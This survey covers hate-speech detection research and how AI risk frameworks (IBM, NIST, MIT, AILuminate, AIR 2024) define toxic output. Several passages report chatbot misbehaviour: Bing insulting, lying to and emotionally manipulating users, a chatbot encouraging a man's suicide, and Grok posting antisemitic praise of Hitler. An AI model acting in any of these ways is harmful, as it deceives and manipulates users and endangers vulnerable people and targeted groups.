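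Definitions of hate speech also differ in which groups they protect. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) counts attacks on people for their politics as hate speech, and gives the tweet "Greens are vermin" as an example. Many other definitions do not protect political opinion. If a classifier trained on one of those definitions lets the tweet pass, it is working as intended, but a test that uses the *HateDay* labels will record an error. Training the classifier on more data labelled under the same definition would not fix this mismatch.

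Training on local language can also improve detection. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on different data and tested it on texts from Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The test covered several kinds of harm, including hate. Training on comments from Singaporean forums gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets. Combining the two raised the score only to 81.5%, even though the team left out some public datasets that lowered it.

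### Testing for particular mistakes

A single F1 score does not show which sentences a classifier gets wrong. Röttger and colleagues based the 29 functional tests in *HateCheck* on earlier research and interviews with people who work on online hate at non-profit organisations. Each test checks one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats, dehumanising comparisons and slurs with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as friendly swearing, reclaimed slurs and insults to members of a profession.

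The team wrote most of the sentences from templates, filling in the target with one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If a classifier flags a sentence about Muslims but passes the same sentence about disabled people, the target must be the reason. In all, 2,563 of the sentences are hateful and 1,165 are not.

Perspective flagged about nine in ten of the hateful sentences, but also more than half of the harmless ones. The classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained on public datasets, including Davidson's, also flagged many harmless sentences. They seemed to rely heavily on particular words, as one would expect of classifiers trained on posts that researchers had found by searching for those words.

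A high score on *HateCheck* is weaker evidence than a low one. Its test sentences are short and clear, and more than two thirds of them are hateful, unlike posts on real websites. A classifier that fails the test on reclaimed slurs has a clear weakness, but one that passes may still miss sarcasm, local slang or an insult that makes sense only as a reply.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on hate like that in text B, which contains no slurs or swear words. It is a collection of about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half hateful and half harmless, and about 98% of them contain no such words. The team produced the statements by giving GPT-3 lists of similar sentences about a group and having it add more. For some of the statements, a second program steered GPT-3 towards hateful sentences that an existing classifier would judge harmless, or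 harmless ones that it would judge hateful.

Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the hateful statements in a sample from *ToxiGen* as hate speech, and they found it hard to tell GPT-3's sentences from human ones. Training an existing classifier on *ToxiGen* also improved its results on three human-written datasets, so the benefit extended beyond GPT-3's style. However, no one has individually checked most of the statements, which take their labels from the examples GPT-3 was given to imitate. If GPT-3 continued a hateful list with a harmless sentence, that sentence may still be labelled as hateful.

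### Quotation and counterspeech

Counterspeech is speech that answers hate, for example by correcting a false claim, supporting the people under attack or condemning what someone said. It often has to repeat the words it opposes, as G does. Classifiers did poorly on such sentences in *HateCheck*, and the problem also occurs in ordinary posts. Tonneau and colleagues looked at harmless tweets that classifiers had given very high hate scores and found that many mentioned someone else's hate speech. One tweet asked whether the person who had called Ukrainians "subhumans" was a political scientist.

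Removing counterspeech is also harmful because counterspeech can reduce hate speech. In *Empathy-based Counterspeech Can Reduce Racist Hate Speech in a Social Media Field Experiment* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive different kinds of reply or none. Replies that asked users to consider the feelings of the people they had attacked led them to delete more of these messages and post fewer new ones over the next four weeks. The effects were small, and replies that used humour or warned of consequences had no consistent effect.

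Toxicity classifiers can also be unfair to people who use reclaimed language. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran the tweets of well-known drag queens and of white nationalists through Perspective. It rated some of the drag queens as more toxic on average than the white nationalists. The drag queens used words such as "bitch" and "gay" affectionately, while the white nationalists often wrote in a more restrained style.

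A developer could reduce these mistakes by giving the classifier the rest of the conversation. This would help with G if the slur appears in an earlier message. It would help less with reclaimed slurs, because the classifier would also need to know or guess the speaker's identity.

### Dialect, identity and the people who label

Some classifiers have treated the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues recall that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced such errors to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Adding harmless texts that contained such words reduced the bias.

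Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a related problem with dialect in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used a program to estimate which tweets in two widely used datasets were in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Annotators had labelled these tweets offensive more often than others, and classifiers trained on the labels widened the difference. One trained on Davidson and colleagues' data flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in a style more typical of white users.

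The different rates of offensive labels could reflect real differences between the tweets. To test whether the annotators' assumptions also played a part, Sap and colleagues showed some annotators a note about a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. These annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive than those who saw the same tweet without a note, so at least part of the bias came from how people read the tweets.

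Annotators' judgements also vary with their political and social attitudes. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and 173 people to rate about 600. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their beliefs about race and free speech. Conservatives and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. These are correlations among American participants, but they mean that a dataset's labels depend partly on whom the researchers recruit.

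### One standard or many

One response to such disagreement is to write detailed rules and train annotators to follow them, whatever they think themselves. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call this the prescriptive approach in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022). In the alternative, descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions and researchers treat the differences as information.

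A fixed standard makes sense when a classifier enforces a rule, because a company can publish the rule, users can appeal to it, and a supervisor can tell an annotator's mistake from a difference of opinion. Tonneau and colleagues took this approach for *HateDay*. Their annotators labelled practice tweets until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the main task, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the great majority of tweets were obviously harmless.

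The objection to a fixed standard is that it hides whose judgement it contains. If two annotators call a sentence harmless and the third, who belongs to the group it describes, calls it hateful, a majority vote removes the opinion of the person with the most relevant experience, and the finished dataset doesn't show that anyone disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping such opinions by training a classifier to predict how individual annotators would respond. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for example half women, and the jurors' predicted votes decide the case. When moderators chose their own juries, the outcome changed for 14% of comments.

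Even when a dataset preserves disagreement between annotators, someone still has to choose whose judgement counts. Sap and colleagues found that some annotators rated anti-Black posts as harmless, apparently because they shared the views in them, which is a problem for giving all opinions equal weight. It is sensible to keep every individual label and state the rule that turns the labels into a decision. Critics can then apply a different rule to the same data, which they can't do if only the majority label is kept.

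### Performance on ordinary posts

Most hate-speech datasets contain a far higher proportion of hate than what people post. Tonneau and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

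The team tested publicly available classifiers on this sample and on two easier kinds of test. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Test material | Average precision |
|---|---|
| *HateCheck* sentences | 87.2% |
| Existing academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% |

Scores fell partly because hate is rare in the sample. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on the tweets, so 9.4% is much better than chance. But the classifiers also confused hate with other abuse. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000 were offensive but not hateful, like text C. The best classifier did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

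Perspective's identity-attack score beat the open-source classifiers in every language except German, although it had not beaten academic classifiers in some earlier tests on standard datasets. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that it did better here because Jigsaw designed it for real comments, while academics designed their classifiers for those datasets.

Results also varied by language. The best tool for each language averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of training data did not explain the differences. Classifiers did better where the groups researchers had studied matched the groups people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76. This would help explain the weak results for English, which has the most data, because political hate was common in the English tweets but rare in the academic datasets. The correlation is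 suggestive at best, since it covers only 12 languages and countries, and some samples contained very few hateful tweets (Kenya's had 31).

Human moderators can make up for some of these errors. If they reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Reviewing 10% would usually raise that to 70% to 90%, but for English it would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day. Social media companies may do better with their private classifiers, user reports and account information, none of which the team could test.

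### Language models as detectors

A general language model can judge a post from written instructions, without any labelled examples. In the *HateDay* study, this worked worse than using a classifier trained for the task. Llama 3.1 had an average precision of 4.6% on the random English tweets, compared with 9% for the best open-source classifier and 10.1% for Perspective. But the team used models from 2024 with 8 billion parameters and tried only one prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

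Tan and colleagues had more success with larger models. They compared the labels of six language models with those of six people and chose the three models that agreed best with the people: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then used these models to label all the training data for LionGuard 2. They also found that training on local examples can greatly improve a small language model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 55% on a benchmark in Singlish, Singapore's mixed form of English, and 90% after further training on Singlish sentences. The benchmark also covers harms other than hate, so the gain for hate speech alone may be different.

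Language models can still be much weaker in some languages than in others. On a Singaporean version of *HateCheck*, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 90% in Singlish and 4% in Tamil, while LionGuard 2's F1 fell from 99% to 65%. The team used GPT-4o mini to translate training comments into Malay and Tamil, but the classifier got worse. They suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong.

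Because hate speech is rare, a detector must make very few false accusations for most of its flags to be correct. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and a model catches 90% of those, it can wrongly flag only about 7 in every 10,000 other tweets for 90% of its flags to be correct. It would have to be that accurate on swearing, quotations and reclaimed slurs too, which human annotators often disagree about.

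## How AI risk frameworks define toxic and harmful output

A company has to decide what counts as toxic before it can choose a classifier or test for toxic output, and it can take its categories from a published risk framework. Five well-known frameworks are IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a profile by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), MIT's AI Risk Repository, the AILuminate standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, and AIR 2024, which researchers compiled from laws and company policies. None of them uses Jigsaw's criterion that a toxic comment is one likely to make people leave a discussion, and their definitions also differ from one another.

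### Wording and consequences

Some definitions concern the wording of a text, and others concern what it may help or lead someone to do. The insult to the user (C) is toxic under a definition based on wording, even if the user laughs it off, but the gentle encouragement to self-harm (D) is not, because it contains no hostile words. A definition based on consequences gives the opposite result for both.

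The courteous sentence that calls an ethnic group less intelligent than others (B) fits neither approach well. Its message is hateful, but its wording is polite and it doesn't help anyone do anything in particular. A framework meant to cover B therefore has to mention hate explicitly, and all five do.

Much of the vocabulary comes from a group led by Laura Weidinger at DeepMind. Their 2021 paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, placed toxic language in the same area as discrimination and exclusion. It put the risk of a model leading users to act unethically or illegally in a separate area, with misinformation. A revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), has an area for discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. It lists several harms that speech can do, such as promoting stereotypes, inciting violence and causing profound offence, though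 only the last depends much on wording. MIT built its own list of domains from the 2022 paper, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites.

### IBM's three entries

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by where they arise: in the data that goes into a model, in its use, in its output, or outside the technology. A company can go through the entries, plan for the risks that apply to its product and document the ones that don't. Three of the entries on output concern toxic or harmful text.

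IBM defines toxic output as "hateful, abusive, and profane (HAP) or obscene content" and adds "behaviors like bullying". Read literally, the "and" would require a text to be hateful, abusive and profane at once. IBM doesn't use the term that way. In *Purifying AI*, an IBM article about filters for such content, Jonker and Gomstyn define the three terms separately:

- Hate speech expresses hatred of people for attributes such as race, religion or disability. It shows an intent to hurt, humiliate or insult them, or to promote violence or disorder.
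- Abusive language is rude or hurtful and aims to bully, debase or demean "someone or something".
- Profanity means "toxic words", such as expletives, insults and sexually explicit language.

Under these definitions, the friendly remark with a swear word (A) is toxic output, because profanity counts even without hostility. C qualifies as both abuse and an insult. The sentence that quotes a slur in order to condemn it (G) may also qualify, since the definition of profanity makes no exception for quotation. B is harder to classify because it demeans a group in outwardly polite language, so a reader has to infer the intent to humiliate. These definitions leave "obscene" undefined.

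IBM's *Toxic output risk for AI* classifies toxic output under value alignment, the problem of making a model behave as people want. IBM's *Spreading toxicity risk for AI* covers the same content when someone uses a model "intentionally" to generate it, and classifies this as misuse. The distinction helps a company choose a remedy. It can retrain a chatbot that insults customers unprompted, but it may need to block an account that uses the chatbot to mass-produce insults. The output may be identical in both cases, so someone has to check what the user asked for.

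IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI* defines the remaining category as "language that leads to physical harm", which may be "overtly violent, covertly dangerous, or otherwise indirectly unsafe". D fits this definition, but advice that helps a fraudster empty someone's bank account does not, because the loss is financial. The definition is hard to apply in advance, since nobody can tell from a text alone whether it will lead to harm. IBM adds, in explaining why the risk matters, that harmful output can create prejudices that lead to future harm. That would bring in B, which the definition leaves out unless the prejudice ends in violence.

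IBM's published examples broaden the categories further. Its example of toxic output is Microsoft's Bing chatbot. According to screenshots shared by users, the chatbot insulted them, lied, sulked and emotionally manipulated them. It also claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. The insults fit the definition and some of the manipulation might count as bullying, but a lie is not hateful, abusive, profane or obscene.

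IBM's atlas illustrates spreading toxicity with the death of a Belgian man by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him to end his life. The definition requires that someone set out to generate hateful or obscene text, and nothing in IBM's account suggests that anyone did. The case closely matches harmful output, for which IBM gives no example. IBM says that its examples are only illustrations, and a company that uses the atlas should go by the definitions. The definition of toxic output in the May 2025 version has the same wording as an entry that IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* dates to March 2024.

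### NIST's two content categories

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its volume on generative AI (AI 600-1) lists twelve risks, two of which have "content" in their names.

NIST's category "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" applies when AI makes it easier to create or find material that threatens people, depicts or urges violence, or draws people into extremism. It also applies when a model advises someone to hurt themselves or break the law. Its second sentence adds difficulty in controlling "public exposure to hateful and disparaging or stereotyping content". The category therefore includes both consequences, as in D, and messages about groups, as in B. Because stereotyping is a lower bar than hatred, NIST's definition covers B more clearly than IBM's does.

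C is a borderline case. An insult is disparaging, but "hateful and disparaging" could mean that a text must be both. NIST's longer discussion of the risk refers to "offensive or hateful language", which would include C. But it is unclear whether an insult in a private chat counts as public exposure. A does not fit naturally in the category.

NIST defines "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" in terms of "imagery". The examples are synthetic images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults made without their consent, and NIST's longer discussion deals almost entirely with such material. The category's name sounds as if it covers abusive text and resembles IBM's definition of toxic output, so someone who matched the categories by name alone would put C here. A chatbot's obscene story, which is text, has no clear place in either category.

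Some of the confusion may come from the public draft, in which NIST called the category "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", a name that suggests advice and leaves out hate. The final document has a broader name, but a footnote still uses the old one. There, NIST suggests that organisations could treat dangerous recommendations as a malfunction of the model and obscene or abusive imagery as misuse by people. This grouping fits a chatbot that volunteers bad advice, but not a user who deliberately generates racist propaganda, which the renamed category also covers. NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across the groups.

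NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A category of harmful content only identifies what to look for, so an organisation still has to estimate how often its own chatbot would produce such content and who would see it.

### MIT's subdomain 1.2

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes more than 1,700 entries collected from 74 existing frameworks. The team sorted these entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content", is the broadest category in any of the five frameworks.

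It covers AI "exposing users to harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content", which may involve "creating, describing, providing advice, or encouraging action". The examples of toxic content range from hate speech, extremism and child sexual abuse material to content that only violates community norms, such as profanity, pornography and "inflammatory political speech". A, B, C and D all fit this definition. This use of "toxic" differs greatly from Jigsaw's because it includes advice that no reader would find rude.

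Two words make the definition's scope particularly unclear. What counts as "inappropriate" depends on the community, and the definition doesn't specify whose norms apply. "Describing" could cover a sober summary of a terrorist attack, since violence is one of the examples. A slightly different version on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page mentions only "providing advice or encouraging action", which gives less reason to include such a summary.

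Other categories in MIT's taxonomy limit what subdomain 1.2 covers. Unequal treatment and unfair representation of groups belong to subdomain 1.1, where B could also go. False information and deliberate misuse each have their own domain. MIT lists the creation of "humiliating or sexual imagery" as an example of targeted manipulation, so a fake nude made to humiliate a colleague could be classified there instead of in subdomain 1.2, although pornography is one of that subdomain's examples.

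This breadth is reasonable for a catalogue, because the team must classify every entry from dozens of frameworks that use "toxic", "harmful" and "offensive" in different ways. The December 2025 version added nine more frameworks and about 200 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). But the definition would not work as an instruction to annotators, because they would have to decide for themselves what is inappropriate.

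### AILuminate: enabling, encouraging or endorsing

AILuminate is a benchmark, so its definitions have to be precise enough for annotators and classifiers to apply. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) set out its twelve categories of hazardous content in *AILUMINATE*:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
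| Nonphysical hazards | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual hazards | Sexual content; specialised advice |

A company can leave out a contextual hazard that doesn't matter for its product. For example, sexual content may be a selling point in one application but unacceptable in one made for children. There is no category for toxicity.

A response about violent, nonviolent or sex-related crimes, weapons, or suicide and self-harm may describe the subject but must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act. Enabling means giving practical help, such as instructions, encouraging means urging someone on, and endorsing means approving. Any one of the three is a violation. A reply that explains why some people self-harm passes. D fails because it encourages self-harm, even though its tone is sympathetic.

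The scope of the self-harm category depends on the person's purpose. A reply may encourage smoking or extreme sports, because injury isn't the purpose of either, but it must not encourage disordered eating. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter and prohibits even descriptions of abuse.

Enabling is the hardest to judge, because almost any fact could help someone do something bad. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to accept general, widely available information unless the user has shown malicious intent. Even when the user seems innocent, a reply can violate the standard by revealing obscure facts or by combining public ones into a plan of action. The standard allows more in fiction. A chatbot must not encourage a user to rob a bank, but it may write a story in which one robber encourages another.

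The test for hate is different and concerns a response's message, which must not "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". B fails this test however courteous it is. The standard allows a response to demean people for their profession, politics or criminal history, so "Greens are vermin" is acceptable, although the *HateDay* annotators would label it as hate speech. The standard also makes an exception for education, which should protect a reply that quotes a slur to explain or condemn it.

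C passes, as does any other insult that doesn't refer to sensitive characteristics. The nearest other category, nonviolent crimes, includes threats, intimidation and psychological abuse, but a single insult is not a crime of that kind. A chatbot could therefore be rude to every user without lowering its score. The standard allows this because it is meant to be a minimum for all models in all regions, according to Ghosh and colleagues, who expect some companies to be stricter.

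The test also solves a problem with IBM's definition of harmful output, because an annotator can judge whether a reply encourages self-harm without knowing what the reader did next. But the result is a weaker measure of actual harm, since a violation in one reply out of a hundred does not mean that one conversation in a hundred hurts someone. Ghosh and colleagues call a potential source of harm a hazard, and say they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

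MLCommons has since changed how annotators apply the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures whether models resist attempts to get round their safety training, uses version 1.4 of the assessment standard. The categories are the same, except that this benchmark leaves out specialised advice. Annotators now score each response separately for "legitimization" and "enablement". Judging by the names, legitimization probably covers encouragement and approval, and enablement covers practical help. On that reading, D would score high for legitimization and low for enablement if it urges self-harm without naming a method.

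A separate document specifies which scores count as violating or non-violating, so MLCommons can change the threshold without asking annotators to label everything again.

### AIR 2024 and the language of existing rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, introduced AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks arranged in four levels from general to specific. The researchers collected these risks from 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, rather than starting from a theory of harm.

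One of the framework's broad headings, content safety, has separate categories for hate and toxicity, violence and extremism, sexual content, child harm, and self-harm. Hate and toxicity is further divided into harassment, hate speech, the spreading of harmful beliefs, and offensive language. The framework therefore covers both C and D, in different categories. Its meaning of "toxicity" is closer to Jigsaw's than MIT's is, because it places dangerous advice elsewhere.

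The method makes AIR 2024 useful to a company that wants to know which rules its chatbot might break, but it also means the list reflects the priorities of whoever wrote those rules. A company may ban something because it is dangerous, because a law requires the ban, or because advertisers dislike it, and the list doesn't show which reason applied.

### The definitions side by side

The following table gives the most natural classification of four of the example texts. "None" means that no category in the framework clearly covers the text.

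| Text | IBM | NIST | MIT | AILuminate | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly swearing | Toxic output | None | 1.2 | None | Offensive language |
| B: polite slight on an ethnic group | Probably toxic output | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 1.2 or 1.1 | Hate | Hate speech or harmful beliefs |
| C: insult to the user | Toxic output | Unclear | 1.2 | None | Harassment |
| D: gentle encouragement to self-harm | Harmful output | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 1.2 | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm |

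All five frameworks cover D, though only MIT's calls it toxic. They disagree mostly about swearing and personal insults. They place E, the sentence that gives a private person's home address, in their privacy categories, which a later section discusses.

Five questions bring out the reasons for these results.

| Category | Wording or consequences? | Who is harmed? | Does intent matter? | Text or images? | Does legality decide? |
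|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, toxic output | Wording and message | People who use the model | Yes; deliberate use has its own entry | Any content | No |
| IBM, harmful output | Consequences | Anyone who suffers physical harm | No | Text | No |
| NIST, dangerous, violent or hateful content | Both | Users and the public | No | Both | Only for advice to break the law |
| NIST, obscene, degrading or abusive content | Nature of the image and its effects | Mainly people in the images | No | Images | No |
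| MIT, 1.2 | Both | Users | MIT records it separately | Any content | No |
| AILuminate | Mostly consequences | Users and other people | Sometimes, if the user shows it | Text | Only for crimes |
| AIR 2024 | Both | Depends on the category | Depends on the category | Any content | No |

Intent can mean something different in each of these three frameworks. IBM considers whether a person set out to produce toxic content. AILuminate's annotators consider the user's purpose only to decide how much information a reply may give. They would accept a general explanation of how locks work for a curious user, but not for one who has just said they plan to commit a burglary. MIT's repository has a separate variable for whether a harm was an expected or unexpected result of a person or an AI system pursuing a goal.

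Legality has become less central to MLCommons' standard. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* explains that version 0.5 focused on activities illegal in most jurisdictions. Version 1.0 still refers to "unlawful" violence, but it also includes legal conduct such as demeaning people for their ethnicity. Because version 1.0 applies one policy everywhere, and the same act may be legal in one country and a crime in another, annotators have to work with a rough common idea of crime.

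### Grok's posts of July 2025

The antisemitic posts that Grok published on 8 July 2025 show how the definitions work on a real case. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and endorsed Holocaust-like violence in response to posts about floods in Texas. Days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

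Under IBM's definitions, Grok's antisemitic posts are toxic output because they are hateful. Some may also count as spreading toxicity, depending on what caused them. Elon Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. If users set out to obtain antisemitic posts, they were misusing the chatbot, and those posts would count as spreading toxicity. xAI instead blamed its own instructions. Willison recorded that these included one telling Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". That instruction encouraged offensive posts but didn't call for antisemitic ones, so by xAI's explanation the posts were a failure of the model and its instructions. They would be harmful output under IBM's definition only if the calls for violence led to physical harm.

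NIST's category of dangerous, violent or hateful content covers the posts on two grounds, because they disparaged Jews in public and some of them were inciting. The category for abusive content does not apply, despite its name, because it does not cover text posts like these.

The AI Incident Database classifies the incident under subdomain 1.2 of MIT's framework, with AI as the cause and the harm as unintentional. A program assigned these labels, so they are weak evidence about intent. They also cannot show that the company, the users and the model may all have played a part.

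The posts fall under AILuminate's hate category because they demeaned people for being Jewish. Those that endorsed mass murder also violate its rule on violent crimes, which explicitly includes genocide. Annotators would not have to choose between the two categories, since Ghosh and colleagues ask only whether a response is unacceptable under any category. Under AIR 2024, the posts are hate speech, and the calls for violence also fall under violence and extremism.

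The frameworks are less consistent about who was harmed. IBM is concerned about toxic output because of its effect on people who interact with the model. In the Grok case, the AI Incident Database names users of X, the Jewish community and the general public, many of whom had never used Grok. The OECD's incident monitor instead sorts incidents by type of harm. Its entry *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) lists harm to human rights, psychological harm, reputational harm and harm to the public interest. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation.

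The antisemitic posts are easy to classify because their wording, message and possible consequences are all objectionable. Grok's offensive comments about politicians and religious beliefs, reported the same week, are harder. Turkey and Poland took action over them, according to an Australian report in the AI Incident Database. An insult to a politician fits both IBM's definition of toxic output and MIT's subdomain 1.2. AILuminate allows such an insult unless it attacks a sensitive characteristic or is a damaging falsehood, which would be defamation. It could also allow a crude remark about a religion, because its hate category protects people and does not mention beliefs.

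### One broad category or many narrow ones

The best argument for a broad category is that it leaves fewer gaps. MIT's subdomain 1.2 covers A, B, C and D, and can also cover kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of yet. AILuminate's longer and more precise list does not cover ordinary insults. A broad category also spares annotators from arguing over whether a call for the murder of an ethnic group is hate or violence, since it is unacceptable either way.

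Broad categories also need less data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety classifier whose developers merged AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven so that each would have enough training examples. When the classifier flags a text under a merged category, a user can look up which original hazards the category contains but can't tell which one applies to the text.

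*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), by contrast, sets out a taxonomy of 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 specific labels. Hate speech, incitement, extremism and the denial of atrocities each have their own label. Every label comes with a definition, a list of dangerous behaviours and a list of permitted ones, which gives a judge more guidance than a word like "inappropriate". The permitted behaviours matter for texts such as G, which resemble violations but aren't.

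A more detailed taxonomy needs more test prompts. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 for each hazard, so testing 84 labels as thoroughly would take 84,000. More labels also create more boundaries for annotators to disagree about.

A single rate of toxic output can hide important differences in severity. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 replies, and one swears in 20 of them while the other encourages self-harm in 20. Under MIT's subdomain 1.2, both produce toxic content 2% of the time, but the second is more dangerous. Separate categories would show this difference and help developers see what to fix. They would also let a company allow swearing in an application for adults while prohibiting it in one for children.

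Where there is enough data, narrow labels are better for testing because testers can add them up into a broad total later, but would have to label the texts again to split a broad total. Their weakness is that a missing label goes unnoticed. For example, AILuminate's twelve categories don't define abuse, so a company that adopts them and also wants its chatbot to be polite has to write its own definition.

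## How one framework's categories are matched to another's

A company that has tested its chatbot under one framework may have to report on it under another. For example, a customer may ask a company with AILuminate results how it manages the risks on NIST's list. The company could run new tests for every NIST category or work out which AILuminate results already apply. To reuse those results, it needs a crosswalk, which is a table showing which categories in one framework correspond to which in another, and how closely.

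Companies also use crosswalks to look for gaps. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, links 51 weaknesses of generative AI systems to protective measures in 25 frameworks. An organisation can use it to see which weaknesses it has no measures against. NIST lists crosswalks that other organisations have written for its own framework, but warns in *Crosswalk Documents* that listing a crosswalk does not mean that either of the matched documents fully covers the other.

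IBM built a machine-readable crosswalk called AI Atlas Nexus. This free software contains all five frameworks compared above, along with several others, and held 556 risks in November 2025. Each link between two risks is a table row that lists the first risk, the relation, the second risk, the grounds for the link, its author and the date. Bagehorn and colleagues explain that scripts convert these tables into a knowledge graph. A program can search this network by starting from one risk, following its links to risks in other frameworks, and collecting the tests and recommended actions attached to them.

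### The five kinds of match

IBM takes its relations from the *SKOS Reference*, a web standard from W3C for linking catalogues and vocabularies. The examples in the table come from IBM's data.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example | Same in reverse? | Holds along a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A and B are interchangeable for a wide range of purposes | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" | Yes | Yes |
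| Close match | A and B are interchangeable for some purposes | IBM's toxic output and NIST's dangerous, violent or hateful content | Yes | No |
| Broad match | B is the wider category | IBM's "evasion attack" to NIST's "information security" | No, it becomes narrow | Only indirectly |
| Narrow match | B is the narrower category | NIST's "information security" to IBM's "evasion attack" | No, it becomes broad | Only indirectly |
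| Related match | A and B have a connection of some other kind | IBM's toxic output and MIT's subdomain 1.2 | Yes | No |

If category B is wider than category A, and C is wider than B, W3C treats C as an indirect wider category of A but does not infer a broad match between A and C.

The relation between A and B determines how far a company can reuse a test for B to assess A. If the match is exact, the test should also work for A. If it is close, someone has to check whether the differences matter for the test's purpose. If B is narrower than A, a failure on B is also a failure on A, but a pass leaves the rest of A untested. For example, a chatbot that never swears may still demean an ethnic group in polite language. If B is wider than A, its test may include some cases of A, but a good overall result can hide a poor result on those cases. If the match is only related, B is worth looking at,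 but the match doesn't show how much of A the test covers.

W3C does not allow chains of close matches because small differences can add up to "compound errors". Chains of related matches are less reliable still, since each link may be a different kind of connection. Mapping Commons' guide *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives cars and car manufacturing as an example of related concepts. Car manufacturing is in turn related to factory accidents, but a car's crash-test results don't measure how safe the factory is.

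### The entry for toxic output

IBM includes the full toxic-output entry in an example notebook that it ran on 27 November 2025. The entry has two close matches, both in NIST's framework, and eleven related matches, but no exact, broad or narrow ones. Three of the related matches are to labels in MIT's repository for a risk's cause, intent and timing. The other ten matches, including the two close ones, are to categories of content.

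| Category | Source | IBM's relation | Relation that the definitions suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | NIST | Close | Close for hate, weak for the rest |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | NIST | Close | Related, since it concerns images |
| Exposure to toxic content (1.2) | MIT | Related | Broad |
| Profanity | Granite Guardian | Related | Narrow |
| Hate speech | ShieldGemma | Related | Narrow |
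| Harassment | ShieldGemma | Related | Mostly narrow |
| Sexually explicit content | ShieldGemma | Related | Narrow, if "obscene" includes it |
| Violent crimes | AILuminate | Related | Related |
| Sex-related crimes | AILuminate | Related | Related |
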